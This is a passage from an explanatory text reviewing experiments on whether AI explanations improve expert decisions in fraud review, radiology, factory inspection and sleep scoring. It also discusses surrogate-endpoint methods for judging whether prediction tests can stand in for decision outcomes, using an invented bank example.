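Prediction and decision results seem most likely to agree when an explanation is plainly bad. In three experiments that Baer and colleagues review, people classified birds, identified architectural styles or solved logic puzzles with an AI's help, and deliberately wrong or inconsistent explanations made them less accurate. People also did worse in Baer's own prediction test when the heat maps were substantially incorrect. The tasks and explanations differed, so the results agree only in direction. Still, they suggest that either kind of test can detect a misleading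 explanation, even if they rank two reasonable explanations differently.

*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a systematic review of experiments with heat maps on images, found that the maps helped people less often in tasks about the image than in tasks about the AI. This fits the view that it is easier to teach people about a model than to improve their decisions. The review also found that the AI's accuracy strongly affected the results, while features of the explanations had surprisingly little effect. These comparisons mix studies with different people and images, so they cannot show that a particular heat map helped with one task and failed with the other.

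Recent research often measures only prediction and treats it as a sign of usefulness. Hong and Roth, for example, use prediction accuracy to measure how useful a language model's explanations are. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) replaces the people with a second model trained to predict the first one's outputs. It justifies this by citing an established positive correlation between simulatability and how useful people judge explanations to be. But people can misjudge which explanations help them catch an AI's errors, which is the outcome that matters for oversight. In the food experiment, most decision-makers found the rules more helpful than the examples, but they caught more of the AI's errors with the examples.

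## Measuring decision outcomes with working experts

Most of the people in these comparisons were online workers with no professional experience of the task. The bank has to observe its loan officers deciding on real applications to find out whether an explanation would help them. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys that found experiments of this kind in only about 5% of evaluations of explanations.

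Studies with working experts are also hard to design well. Two experiments with the same three fraud analysts, the same retailer and the same model found opposite answers to whether the model's score made the analysts more accurate.

### Two experiments with the same fraud analysts

A large online retailer uses a model to score each purchase for fraud risk from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approves purchases that score below 500, about 82% of the total, and declines those above 617, about 3%. Human analysts decide most of the rest, so they mainly see purchases whose scores don't clearly indicate whether they are fraudulent.

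In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had three professional analysts, who already used this system, decide whether to accept or decline past purchases. The analysts reviewed 200 purchases with only the transaction details, then 200 with the model's score as well. They then reviewed 300 with each of three explainers: LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for models built from decision trees. Each explanation listed six features, with those that raised the risk score in red and those that lowered it in green.

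The researchers chose the purchases so that half were fraudulent. Normally, about 15% of the purchases the retailer's analysts review are fraudulent. The last column of the table shows estimated accuracy at that 15% rate, assuming the analysts would have caught the same share of frauds and blocked the same share of legitimate sales.

| What the analysts saw | Frauds caught | Legitimate sales blocked | Seconds per decision | Accuracy at 50% fraud | Estimated accuracy at 15% fraud |
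|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 | 62.0% | 77.0% |
| Details and score | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 | 51.0% | 72.1% |
| With LIME | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 | 58.6% | 80.5% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 | 56.5% | 78.1% |
| With SHAP | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 | 59.7% | 79.5% |

In the experiment, analysts were most accurate with the details alone. At the real fraud rate, they would have been more accurate with any of the explanations, because blocking fewer legitimate sales matters more when most sales are legitimate. The estimate is rough, since analysts who meet fraud less often may also become less suspicious. But it shows that the mix of cases alone can change which display looks best. (At the real rate, approving every purchase would be 85% accurate, better than any of these results.)

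Explanations seemed to recover much of the accuracy that analysts lost when they saw the score. Averaged over the three methods, accuracy was about 7 percentage points higher with an explanation than with the score alone. Jesus and colleagues did not find this difference statistically significant, and a rough 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to 15 points.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with the same analysts and new purchases. They kept fraud at its real rate of 15% and used 500 purchases in each condition. Analysts could now escalate a doubtful purchase to a senior colleague, as they can at work. The researchers also measured the financial cost of mistakes and added two kinds of placebo explanation.

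### Choosing what to compare the explanation with

An experiment can measure what an explanation adds only if it includes a condition that shows the AI's output alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues give the example of a 2018 trial in which five anesthesiologists tried to anticipate dangerously low blood oxygen during surgery. The doctors did better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than with neither, but the improvement may have come entirely from the predictions.

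Amarasinghe and colleagues showed some purchases with placebo explanations, which listed either six randomly chosen features or irrelevant facts such as the last two digits of the computer's internet address.

A bank could run the same conditions with its loan officers. If it had to drop one, it should still keep the condition that shows only the recommendation.

### Counting mistakes in money

A retailer loses more by approving a fraudulent $2,000 purchase than by blocking a legitimate $20 one. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore used percent dollar regret, the share of achievable revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions. With their chosen weights, the formula is

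regret = (0.8 × value of legitimate sales blocked + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all legitimate sales)

A legitimate sale has a weight of 4, which counts the current purchase as 1 and adds 3 because the researchers expected each customer to bring in future business worth three times as much. They put the loss from blocking the sale at 0.8 times the current purchase, assuming that half of blocked customers would abandon the purchase and 10% would never return (0.5 + 0.1 × 3).

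Approving a fraud has a weight of 3 because the retailer loses the goods, refunds the cardholder and pays fees, and may attract more fraud. Amarasinghe and colleagues print this weight as −3, which makes sense as a change in revenue. The weight has to be positive in a formula for lost revenue, because a negative weight would make every missed fraud reduce the regret.

Suppose analysts review 100 purchases of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent. The legitimate sales are worth 85 × $100 × 4 = $34,000 to the retailer.

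| | Legitimate sales blocked | Frauds approved | Accuracy | Revenue lost | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious analysts | 10 | 8 | 82% | $3,200 | 9.4% |
| Lenient analysts | 4 | 10 | 86% | $3,320 | 9.8% |
| Approving everything | 0 | 15 | 85% | $4,500 | 13.2% |

The lenient analysts make four fewer mistakes but lose the retailer more money. With these weights, a missed fraud costs 3.75 times as much as a blocked sale of the same value, so analysts should block any purchase with more than about a 21% chance of fraud.

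Regret is also less stable than accuracy, because one expensive purchase can dominate it. If one of the eight frauds that the cautious analysts missed had been worth $1,000, their regret would have been 17.4% and their accuracy would have been the same.

The researchers assumed that the senior analyst always decides escalated purchases correctly but takes ten minutes on each. An analyst who escalated everything would have no regret, so the retailer has to consider regret together with time.

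### How the analysts used the explanations

| What the analysts saw | Regret | Frauds caught | Legitimate sales blocked | Escalated | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 9.5% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51.3 |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 65.6 |
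| With LIME | 11.6% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 57.7 |
| With random features | 9.0% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62.2 |

The score raised accuracy from 76.6% to 82.2%, although it had lowered accuracy by 11 points in the earlier experiment. Regret barely changed, because analysts blocked fewer legitimate sales but caught no more fraud. They also decided 28 seconds faster on average, probably mostly because they escalated less often. At ten minutes per escalation, 3.7 fewer escalations per 100 purchases would save about 22 seconds per purchase.

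Adding an explanation did not significantly change regret, accuracy or the number of escalations. It slowed analysts down by 16 seconds with TreeSHAP (the version of SHAP for tree-based models) and 14 seconds with TreeInterpreter. The difference with LIME was smaller and not significant.

These results give the retailer no evidence that explanations helped analysts catch fraud, and some reason to worry that they led analysts to miss it. Analysts caught about 39% of frauds with the three real explanation methods and 49% with the score alone. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 23 points worse with explanations to 3 points better.

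Analysts were most accurate with LIME, at 83.2%, but their regret was also the highest of any condition, at 11.6%. If every purchase had been worth the same, their error rates would have produced a regret of about 9.7%. Some of their mistakes with LIME were therefore probably on unusually expensive purchases, which may have been due to chance.

Analysts felt that the explanations helped. They said they were sure of their decision 12% of the time with the details alone and 24% with the score, and real explanations raised this by more than 10 percentage points. With random or irrelevant explanations, their confidence was about the same as with the score alone, and they rated the available information as worse than the details alone, even though it included those details. So the analysts could tell real explanations from random or irrelevant ones, but regret was similar with both.

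Neither experiment established that explanations made the analysts more accurate. Amarasinghe and colleagues call their conclusion "drastically different" from that of the earlier study, which they say found a significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues had reported that gain as non-significant. The effect of the score did reverse. Because the researchers changed the fraud rate, the available actions and the number of purchases at the same time, nobody can tell which change caused the reversal.

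### What a fixed order and three analysts leave uncertain

Amarasinghe and colleagues assigned purchases to conditions at random, so no condition should have had systematically harder cases. But the analysts went through the conditions in a fixed order: first the details alone, then the score, then the explanations, with TreeSHAP first and the placebos last. Anything that changed over time, such as practice or boredom, could therefore be mistaken for an effect of the display.

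Practice usually makes people faster, so it would not explain why the analysts slowed down when explanations appeared, but novelty might. The researchers suggest that the analysts spent longer on TreeSHAP because it was the first explanation they saw, and that they had learned to ignore unhelpful explanations by the time they reached the placebos. If so, the delay might have faded within weeks. The order of the conditions also weakens the comparison between real explanations and placebos, because the analysts were most experienced when they saw the placebos.

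Confidence rose as the experiment went on, possibly because of practice, but it fell again with the placebos at the end, so practice alone cannot explain the pattern.

With only three analysts, the study also provides little evidence about how other analysts would respond. The researchers found the same delays after adjusting for differences in the analysts' speed, which supports a claim about these three people, the only analysts available for this work. To generalize to others, a researcher would calculate the explanation's effect for each analyst and treat those three numbers as the data. The 95% confidence interval would then extend 4.3 standard errors on either side of the average, compared with about two in a large sample.

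People in the same job can also react very differently. In the first experiment, all three analysts reviewed some of the same purchases. They agreed on 77% of these when they saw only the details and on 63% when they saw the score, though the number of shared purchases was small.

A bank with 40 loan officers could avoid both problems. It could randomly assign half of them to see explanations, or have every officer use each display for several weeks, in random order. It should also give the officers time to learn. The fraud analysts received no feedback on their decisions during the experiment, which they called an important difference from their normal work.

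### Heat maps in a factory and a radiology study

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that explanations can help experts. In its two experiments, everyone saw the same AI score, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map. In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens factory inspected 200 images of circuit boards for defects. In the second, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. About 14% of the images in each experiment showed a defect or lesion.

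The main outcome was balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on normal images and accuracy on abnormal images. The values in the last two rows of the table come from applying the signal detection formulas to the group averages.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
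| Correct AI outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.61 | 4.06 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Bias (c) | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Heat maps improved balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points for the factory workers and 4.7 for the radiologists. Both gains were statistically significant, and neither group took longer to decide. The factory workers became much better at telling the AI's errors from its correct outputs, whereas the radiologists mostly became more willing to accept its outputs, including more of its errors.

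With heat maps, the radiologists accepted more of the AI's answers and still became more accurate, because the AI was usually right. For every 150 X-rays, they followed about 12 more correct outputs and missed about one more AI error. They found 90.4% of lesions with or without heat maps, so the improvement came from raising fewer false alarms. A hospital might welcome that, but this experiment doesn't support using heat maps to help radiologists catch the AI's mistakes.

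Senoner and colleagues attribute the improvement to experts following the AI more often when it is right and overruling it more often when it is wrong, but only the factory results fit this explanation.

Even there, the evidence about errors rests on very few images. The AI's reported accuracy implies that it misjudged only five of the 200 circuit boards and five of the 50 X-rays. Workers with heat maps overruled 126 of 130 wrong outputs, and workers without them overruled 95 of 110, but all of these outputs were for the same five boards. To learn whether heat maps help with other kinds of error, the factory would need to test more boards that the AI gets wrong, not just more workers.

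The study also had no placebo heat maps. A map that highlighted random spots might have made workers inspect the boards more carefully, though that seems unlikely to produce so large a gain without slowing them down.

### Other trials with medical experts

Prinster and colleagues (2024, *Radiology*) compared two kinds of explanation for AI advice about X-rays. According to Kraft and colleagues' summary, radiologists were more accurate, and more receptive to the AI's advice, when the explanation pointed to features of the image than when it referred to prototypes. The explanations influenced them largely without their noticing. The comparison shows which kind of explanation to prefer, but not whether either is better than the advice alone. Greater receptivity also helps only when the advice is right.

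*Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) reports a study in which radiologists assessed lung nodules on CT scans with a model that was right half the time. When the model was right, the radiologists did best if it showed them both similar nodules and scores for the nodule's attributes. When it was wrong, the explanations could persuade them to accept its mistake. The radiologists had only the image to work with. In a hospital, they would also know the patient's history, which might make them harder to persuade.

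Written explanations have produced a more encouraging result. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short history and at least one scan. A control group worked alone. The others received one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons for each.

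Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group, who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Those who saw a list of possible diagnoses were not significantly more accurate than the control group, although the list was the longest of the three formats.

However, some radiologists received more accurate advice than others. GPT-4 diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a plain answer, so radiologists who copied the AI would have been 5 percentage points more accurate with the step-by-step version. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors, but part of the gain in accuracy may have come from better advice. To separate these effects, researchers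 could generate the reasoning and the diagnosis together, then hide the reasoning from half of the radiologists.

Kraft and colleagues studied eight professionals who mark arousals, brief interruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings of brain waves and breathing. An AI suggested where arousals began. In some conditions it also showed which signals had influenced it, its confidence level and the minimum level required for a suggestion. The professionals received this help either from the start or to check recordings they had already marked themselves.

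Kraft and colleagues report that explanations improved performance by about 30% when the scorers used the AI as a check. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of arousals found and the share of marks that were correct. They then divided each scorer's F1 score by the AI's own score on the same recording. But each condition used a different patient's recording, and the AI happened to do worse on the one with explanations, so scorers' results in that condition were divided by a smaller number.

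| AI used as a check | Scorers' F1 with AI | AI's F1 alone | Scorers relative to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions only | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Suggestions with explanations | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

The scorers' own F1 rose by about 13%, and the rest of the 30% comes from dividing by a lower number. When scorers had the AI from the start, their F1 was lower with explanations (0.54) than without (0.58), though their result relative to the AI was slightly higher.

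The choice of reference annotations matters even more. These F1 scores measure how well the scorers matched the annotations used to train the AI, so anyone who copied the AI would tend to score well. Kraft and colleagues also built a consensus from the marks that the eight participants and the original annotators made without AI. Judged against that consensus, the AI did not improve the participants' average F1. When they checked their work with the AI, each participant added an average of about 13 correct marks and 34 incorrect ones. Kraft and colleagues conclude that the participants could not reliably distinguish the AI's good suggestions from its bad ones.

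All eight participants, however, said the explanations helped them verify the AI's suggestions, and on average they trusted the AI with explanations slightly more than their own unaided scoring. They also took about twice as long with explanations, partly because the study required participants to engage with them.

### The average effect across experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in which people worked with an AI, with some experiments contributing several. On average, the person and the AI together did worse than whichever of them did better alone. Whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference.

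That finding is a reason not to expect explanations to help by default, but it does not measure the effect of adding explanations to an AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues compared experiments with and without explanations, and these also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. They also compared each team with the better of the person and the AI working alone, not with people who had only the AI's output. An average near zero could also hide large effects in both directions. Even among experts, the results range from a large gain in the Siemens factory to slower decisions and possibly more missed fraud at the retailer.

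### Whether the expert can check the explanation

Fok and Weld's argument about verification could account for this range. It implies that an explanation should help most when the expert can check it against something visible in the case.

The factory experiment fits this well. Workers had a picture of a faultless circuit board beside the one they were inspecting, and the heat map marked where the AI suspected a defect. They could compare that spot in both pictures to see whether a component was missing. Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment with online workers, who gained 6.3 points from the heat maps, almost as much as the factory staff. The similar gains make sense if comparing two pictures requires little expertise.

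A fraud analyst has no such picture. An explanation might show that the shipping address raised the risk score, but she could already see the address, and she would have to contact the customer to find out whether the cardholder placed the order. The analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues that they wanted to know how past decisions involving the highlighted features had turned out, which would at least have given them a basis for comparison.

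Sleep scoring also fits, because experts disagree so much about what counts as an arousal. The scorers' chance-corrected agreement was only about 0.1, where 1 is perfect. An explanation that points to a stretch of brain waves cannot help much with verification if experts disagree about what that stretch shows.

The radiology results are harder to explain this way. Radiologists could compare a heat map with the X-ray, or a list of attributes with the nodule, but wrong advice still sometimes persuaded them. Perhaps they could see which area the AI had used but not whether the shadow there was a lesion. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which contrasts written and visual explanations of chest X-rays, usefully classifies explanations both by whether the AI's advice is correct and by how correct the explanation itself is.

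| | Less correct explanation | More correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Revealing | Misleading |
| Right advice | Confusing | Convincing |

An expert who carefully checks an explanation will catch a wrong diagnosis if the explanation reveals the error. But an explanation can accurately describe features of the image even when the diagnosis is wrong, and checking it may then only reassure the expert. Explanations therefore need to be easy to check, and they also need to tend to be worse when the advice is wrong.

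A simpler account, as with the hotel reviews, is that explanations make people follow an AI that is better than they are. This would explain the radiologists' results in Senoner and colleagues' study, where the AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 82.2% and radiologists who saw only its score reached 79.1%. It cannot fully explain the factory results, because workers who saw explanations also overruled more of the AI's errors.

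These accounts were fitted to a handful of experiments that differ in many ways, so they need a direct test. Researchers could repeat Senoner and colleagues' task but remove the picture of the faultless board for half the workers, keeping everything else the same. If heat maps help because workers can check them against the picture, they should help less without it.

The idea suggests which explanations the bank could try first. A loan officer can check "Declared income is below $30,000" against a payslip, and she may discover that the model received the wrong figure. A statement that the applicant's spending pattern raised his risk gives her nothing to check, even if it describes the model perfectly.

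## Testing whether a simulation score can replace the decision outcome

A study with working experts can take months, so the bank would like to use quick prediction tests to infer which explanations will help its officers decide. Medical researchers have a similar problem when they test whether a drug might prolong life, because counting deaths takes years. They often measure something that changes sooner, such as tumor growth, and call it a surrogate endpoint. Statisticians have spent decades working out when an effect on a surrogate justifies a conclusion about the real outcome. In the bank's case, the treatment is an explanation, the surrogate is the prediction score, and the outcome is the quality of the officers' decisions.

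### Prentice's criterion

The statistician Ross Prentice gave the first formal definition of a surrogate in 1989. A measure is a surrogate for an outcome if a valid test of whether a treatment affects the measure is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the outcome. Prediction scores would meet this definition only if explanations changed decisions exactly when they changed the scores.

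Checking this definition directly would take many experiments, so Prentice proposed conditions that researchers can check in one. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, set them out. The treatment must affect both the surrogate and the outcome, and the surrogate must predict the outcome. Finally, once researchers know a person's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the person received must not help them predict the outcome. In symbols, with T for the outcome, S for the surrogate and Z for the treatment:

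f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S)

This last condition is Prentice's criterion. At the bank, it means officers with the same prediction score should decide equally well whether or not they saw the explanation.

Among the four invented loan officers, prediction and decision scores correlated at more than .97, yet the explanation raised only the prediction scores. Comparing officers with equal prediction scores gives this:

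| Prediction score | Decision accuracy without explanation | Decision accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 74% | 71% |
| 75% | 80% | 73% |
| 85% | 84% | 79% |

The criterion fails at every score because an officer who scores 75% without help is more experienced than one who needs the explanation to reach 75%, and experience is what improves decisions. A simulation score can therefore correlate almost perfectly with the decision outcome within a single trial and still be useless as a surrogate for it.

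Real trials rarely give such a clear answer. For a surrogate to pass, the treatment must have no detectable effect on the outcome after accounting for the surrogate, but a small trial may miss a remaining effect. Other statisticians suggested estimating the share of the treatment's effect that the surrogate explains. When Buyse and colleagues did this for two trials of ovarian cancer drugs, they estimated a share of 134% (95% confidence interval 73% to 195%), although a true share could not exceed 100%. The treatment's effect on survival was also not statistically significant, so the trials failed an earlier condition. This will often happen, because researchers look for surrogates when the evidence on the outcome itself is weak.

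### When the surrogate improves and the outcome gets worse

The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress irregular heartbeats. Heart-attack survivors who have many irregular beats are more likely to die, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. The US Food and Drug Administration approved them for their effect on heart rhythm. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) then compared them with a placebo in heart-attack survivors whose irregular beats the drugs had suppressed. More patients died on the drugs than on the placebo.

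Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. A treatment improves the surrogate, and better surrogate values go with better outcomes, yet the treatment makes outcomes worse. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain how surrogates can mislead, and each of their reasons has a counterpart at the bank. The surrogate may be associated with the outcome without causing it, as when experience improves both predictions and decisions. The outcome may also depend on other causes, such as whether an officer checks the applicant's payslip. Finally, the treatment may have side effects, since an explanation could teach officers how the model behaves while also making them trust it too much or look less closely at the applicant.

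Side effects may explain why, in the apartment-pricing study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, seeing a simple model's weights helped people predict its output but made them worse at correcting its most serious mistake. Ratings of helpfulness can also mislead. In an experiment described in *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023), people matched documents as a simplified version of assigning reviewers to scientific papers. Most people who saw highlights from standard explanation methods found them helpful, but they made worse decisions than people who saw only the model's output.

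### Combining several cheap measures

If one score misses too much, researchers can combine several. The economist Susan Athey and colleagues developed the surrogate index for outcomes that take years to appear, such as employment after a job-training program. Researchers first fit a formula that predicts the long-term outcome from all the short-term measures, using data that include both. They then run an experiment that records only the short-term measures, use the formula to predict each person's outcome, and compare the average predictions for the treated and untreated groups.

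The bank could build an index from how accurately officers predict the model's outputs, both right and wrong, how accurate they are on edited cases, and how long they spend on each file. To do this, it would need past test results and scored lending decisions for the same officers.

The method assumes that the experiment assigns explanations at random, which the bank can arrange. It also assumes that the explanation affects decisions only through the measures in the index, which is Prentice's criterion applied to the whole set. Finally, the measures must relate to the outcome in the same way in the past data and the new experiment.

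Among the four officers, each additional 10 points on the prediction test without the explanation goes with 4.8 more points of decision accuracy. An index fitted to those scores would predict that the explanation improves decision accuracy by 4.8 points, when it actually has no effect. Recording years of experience might help, because an index fitted to enough officers could separate the benefit of experience from the benefit of understanding the model. But the bank could not tell from the index alone whether another important factor was missing.

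### Comparing effects across many trials

Buyse and colleagues take a different approach, which does not require knowing how the treatment works. In each of many trials, they estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, α, and its effect on the outcome, β. They then fit a line through these pairs:

predicted β = a + b × α

The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in β that the line explains. If it is 1, the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome exactly. The line also gives a prediction interval for the effect on the outcome in a new trial that measures only the surrogate.

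A single trial gives only one pair of effects, α on the surrogate and β on the true outcome. Researchers can still divide β by α, which is 0.65 in the two ovarian cancer trials, and multiply the next trial's surrogate effect by that ratio to predict its effect on the outcome. But this assumes that the line relating the two effects passes through zero, and researchers cannot tell from one point how far other trials would fall from that line.

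Buyse and colleagues tested whether the time until cancer progressed could serve as a surrogate for survival, using four ovarian cancer trials with 1,194 patients. They found four trials too few, so they treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a separate trial, which gave them 50 units. The trial-level R² was .94, and they accepted the surrogate.

Their other example was a trial of a treatment for macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys vision. Across 36 treatment centers, the treatment's effect on eyesight after six months explained 69% of the variation in its effect after a year. They judged this too low for the six-month test to be a reliable surrogate, although both measurements used the same eye test. Predicting a model's outputs and deciding who gets a loan differ far more than those two measurements do.

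All 50 ovarian cancer units compared the same two drug combinations, so the result may not hold for a new kind of drug. Weir and Taylor describe a ranking of evidence for surrogates. Biological plausibility is the weakest, followed by a correlation between the surrogate and the outcome across patients. The strongest evidence comes from randomized trials showing that treatments that improve the surrogate also improve the outcome. Those trials should concern the same disease and class of treatment. By this standard, evidence about heat maps would not justify using a prediction test to choose among written explanations.

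### Eight invented trials

In explanation research, a trial compares one explanation with the AI's output alone on one task, in both a prediction test and a decision test.

Suppose the bank has run eight such trials on loan review. The gains below are invented and show the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Explanation | Simulation gain | Decision gain | Decision gain predicted by the line |
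|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −2 | −0.8 |
| B | 2 | 1 | −0.2 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 6 | 3 | 1.2 |
| E | 8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| F | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| G | 12 | 2 | 3.2 |
| H | 14 | 4 | 3.8 |

The best-fitting line is

decision gain = −0.83 + 0.33 × simulation gain

Simulation gain explains 58% of the variation in decision gain, a statistically significant relationship (p = .03). Each additional point of simulation gain is associated with only a third of a point of decision gain, so the bank should not expect the two gains to be equal. Effects on surrogate outcomes tend to be larger in medicine too. Weir and Taylor cite an analysis of 185 trials, in which trials using surrogates found effects 28% to 48% larger, on average, than trials using outcomes important to patients.

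Now suppose a ninth explanation raises prediction scores by 10 points. The line predicts a decision gain of 2.5 points. The 95% prediction interval is

2.5 ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

In this formula, n is the number of trials, x is the new simulation gain, and x̄ is the average gain in the eight trials, which is 7. The typical distance of the trials from the line, s, is 1.49 points. The multiplier t is 2.45 for eight trials, compared with 1.96 for a very large number of trials, and the sum in the denominator is 168. These values give an interval from −1.5 to 6.5 points, so the bank cannot rule out that the ninth explanation would make its officers' decisions worse, even though the relationship is significant and the prediction score is good.

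*Surrogate threshold effect* (Burzykowski and Buyse, 2006) proposed reporting the smallest effect on a surrogate that predicts a nonzero effect on the outcome. Here, that is a simulation gain of 16.7 points, where the lower end of the prediction interval rises above zero. The line rises above zero at 2.5 points. No explanation in the eight trials raised the simulation score by more than 14 points, so the bank would also have to assume that the line continues beyond the data.

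The next table shows what would happen with more trials if the line, the scatter around it and the spread of simulation gains stayed the same.

| Number of trials | Predicted decision gain for a 10-point simulation gain (95% interval) | Smallest simulation gain that predicts a decision gain |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −1.5 to 6.5 | 16.7 |
| 20 | −0.7 to 5.7 | 12.4 |
| 40 | −0.6 to 5.6 | 11.8 |
| Unlimited | −0.4 to 5.4 | 11.3 |

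Increasing the number of trials from eight to 20 narrows the interval considerably, but adding more hardly narrows it further, because most of the remaining width comes from the scatter around the line. Some of this scatter may be due to chance. If each group makes 2,000 decisions and gets about 75% of them right, the measured decision gain has a standard error of about 1.4 points, almost as large as the scatter, so the true effects could lie much closer to the line than the measured ones. If they do, the bank would learn more from larger trials than from additional ones.

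Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care considers the evidence for a surrogate highly reliable only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is at least .85. In the bank's eight trials, the correlation is .76, with an interval from about .13 to .95. With eight trials, the bank would need a correlation of about .97 to meet the standard. Regulators do not always require such evidence. Weir and Taylor report that in one review of surrogate-based approvals, 61% of the FDA's cancer drug approvals had no documented correlation between the surrogate and mortality.

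### Finding enough trials

The published literature almost certainly has too few comparable pairs to fit such a line. The apartment experiments come closest, because the same people predicted the model's output and estimated prices, either with or without seeing its weights. They provide two pairs, one for the two-feature model and one for the eight-feature model, both from online workers on a single task. The food experiments of Buçinca and colleagues provide none, because nobody made predictions without an explanation. Hase and Bansal measured only prediction, and the fraud studies measured only decisions.

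LIME raised students' accuracy in predicting an income model's outputs in one study but did not reduce the fraud analysts' losses in another. The people, the task, the AI and the measure all differed between the studies, and any of them could explain the contrast, so we can't tell from these results whether prediction tests are a poor guide to decisions.

A study across many banks could supply proper pairs. The banks would agree on one lending decision, one model and one set of past applications with known outcomes. They would test 20 explanations, chosen to differ widely in how much they teach people about the model. Some should be placebos or deliberately inaccurate, because it is hard to fit a line when all the simulation gains are similar.

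Each bank would randomly assign some officers to the prediction test and others to the decision test. Within each test, it would randomly decide who sees which explanation and who sees none. The tests use different officers because, if the same officers took both, a group that happened to contain more capable officers would do better on both, and chance alone would make the two gains appear related. The same problem may have inflated the ovarian cancer result, since some hospitals contributed as few as two patients and patients' progression and survival times were closely correlated.

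*Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures* (Buyse, 2011) notes that researchers can also divide one large trial into smaller units, such as the participating countries. The banks could serve as units here, which would show whether the relationship holds from one bank to another. But testing a single explanation at 20 banks would reveal little about the next explanation, so the number of different explanations matters more than the number of banks.

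The banks should also leave a few explanations out when fitting the line, then use it to predict their decision gains before measuring those gains. If the results fall outside the prediction intervals more often than expected, the prediction test is not a safe substitute for measuring decisions, even for explanations like those the banks have already tried.

This study would be expensive. Measuring error-catching takes nearly 8,000 cases per condition at a 5% error rate, so testing 20 explanations would take about 160,000 loan files, not counting the comparison group. At ten minutes per file, officers would spend about 27,000 hours, or roughly 13 years of full-time work for one person. Using a larger share of files with model errors would reduce the number needed, but officers who see errors more often may behave differently. A regulator or an industry association might pay for such a study,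 but a single bank probably would not.

### Programs in place of participants

Some researchers instead replace the participants with simulated user evaluations (SimEvals), which are machine-learning models that receive the same information a participant would. Chen and Talwalkar explain that a researcher trains one SimEval for each explanation method, using cases with known answers, and then measures its accuracy on new cases. High accuracy shows that the information helps predict the right answer. They recommend using SimEvals to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace those tests, because SimEvals are not designed to imitate how people decide.

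In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried SimEvals on the retailer's fraud data. They trained each one on 1,000 purchases to identify fraud from the transaction details, the model's score and, except in the comparison condition, an explanation. They then tested it on the 500 purchases that the analysts had reviewed in the same condition. The table shows regret, the revenue lost through wrong decisions, so lower is better.

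| Information shown | Fraud model alone | SimEval | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details and score | 13.3% | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.2% | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| With TreeSHAP | 10.9% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| With LIME | 16.4% | 10.3% | 11.6% |

Neither the SimEvals nor the analysts did significantly better with an explanation than with the score alone. Martin and colleagues take this agreement as initial evidence for running SimEvals before user studies.

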